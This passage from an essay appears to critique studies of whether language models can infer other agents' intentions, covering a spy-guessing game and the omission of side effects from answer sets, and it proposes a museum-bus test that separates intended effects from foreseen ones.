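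If players voted at random and never tied, the spy would survive one game in three, so the citizens in the main contest identified the spy much more often than they would have by chance. The four models in the study, the best of which was GPT-4o, were already old in 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what newer models can do.

It is also unclear how much of the result comes from inferring intentions. A spy wins by sounding like a citizen, which depends on its word choice as well as on what it has inferred about the others. An additional measure, the attributional score, is higher when a player's descriptions resemble the citizens' word more than the spy's, and when they resemble the other players' descriptions. A player could score well by giving vague descriptions. Neither this score nor the win rate directly measures whether a player inferred the right roles.

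Quan and colleagues acknowledge that "intention" in the game means only the role of spy or citizen. Players do not choose their roles, and they all have the same goal of convincing the others that they are citizens. The action-effect heuristic would correctly attribute this goal to all six players, so it would not help anyone find the spy.

### Scoring side effects

None of these tests shows whether a system that identifies the right goal can also tell intended effects from ones that were only foreseen, because the designers left side effects out of the possible answers. Copying a file uses up disk space, but using up disk space was not among the 19 goals that the Linux system could choose from, so the system never had to reject it. In the experiment with shapes, the possible answers were all places to put the grey shape. In the spy game, a citizen who describes her word also helps the spy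 to guess it, but the only possible answers were "spy" and "citizen".

Ward and colleagues did vary which outcomes were guaranteed, but they were studying what language models themselves intend. A test of observers would need agents who perform the same action with the same effects for different reasons. Suppose researchers ask half of a group of volunteers to visit the museum and the other half to get rid of some foreign coins, and everyone takes the museum bus. If the researchers grade answers by where people went, a system that always answers "the museum" will get a perfect score, although it is wrong about the goals of half the volunteers.

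The researchers could instead ask the system whether each volunteer intends to be at the museum and whether he intends to spend money. They would have to give it some evidence that distinguishes the two volunteers' intentions, such as a record of what each did before boarding. They could then ask it what each would do if a free shuttle to the museum arrived. The museum visitor would take the shuttle, and the volunteer with the coins would wait for the bus. A system that had only learned to associate the bus with the museum would predict that both would take the shuttle.
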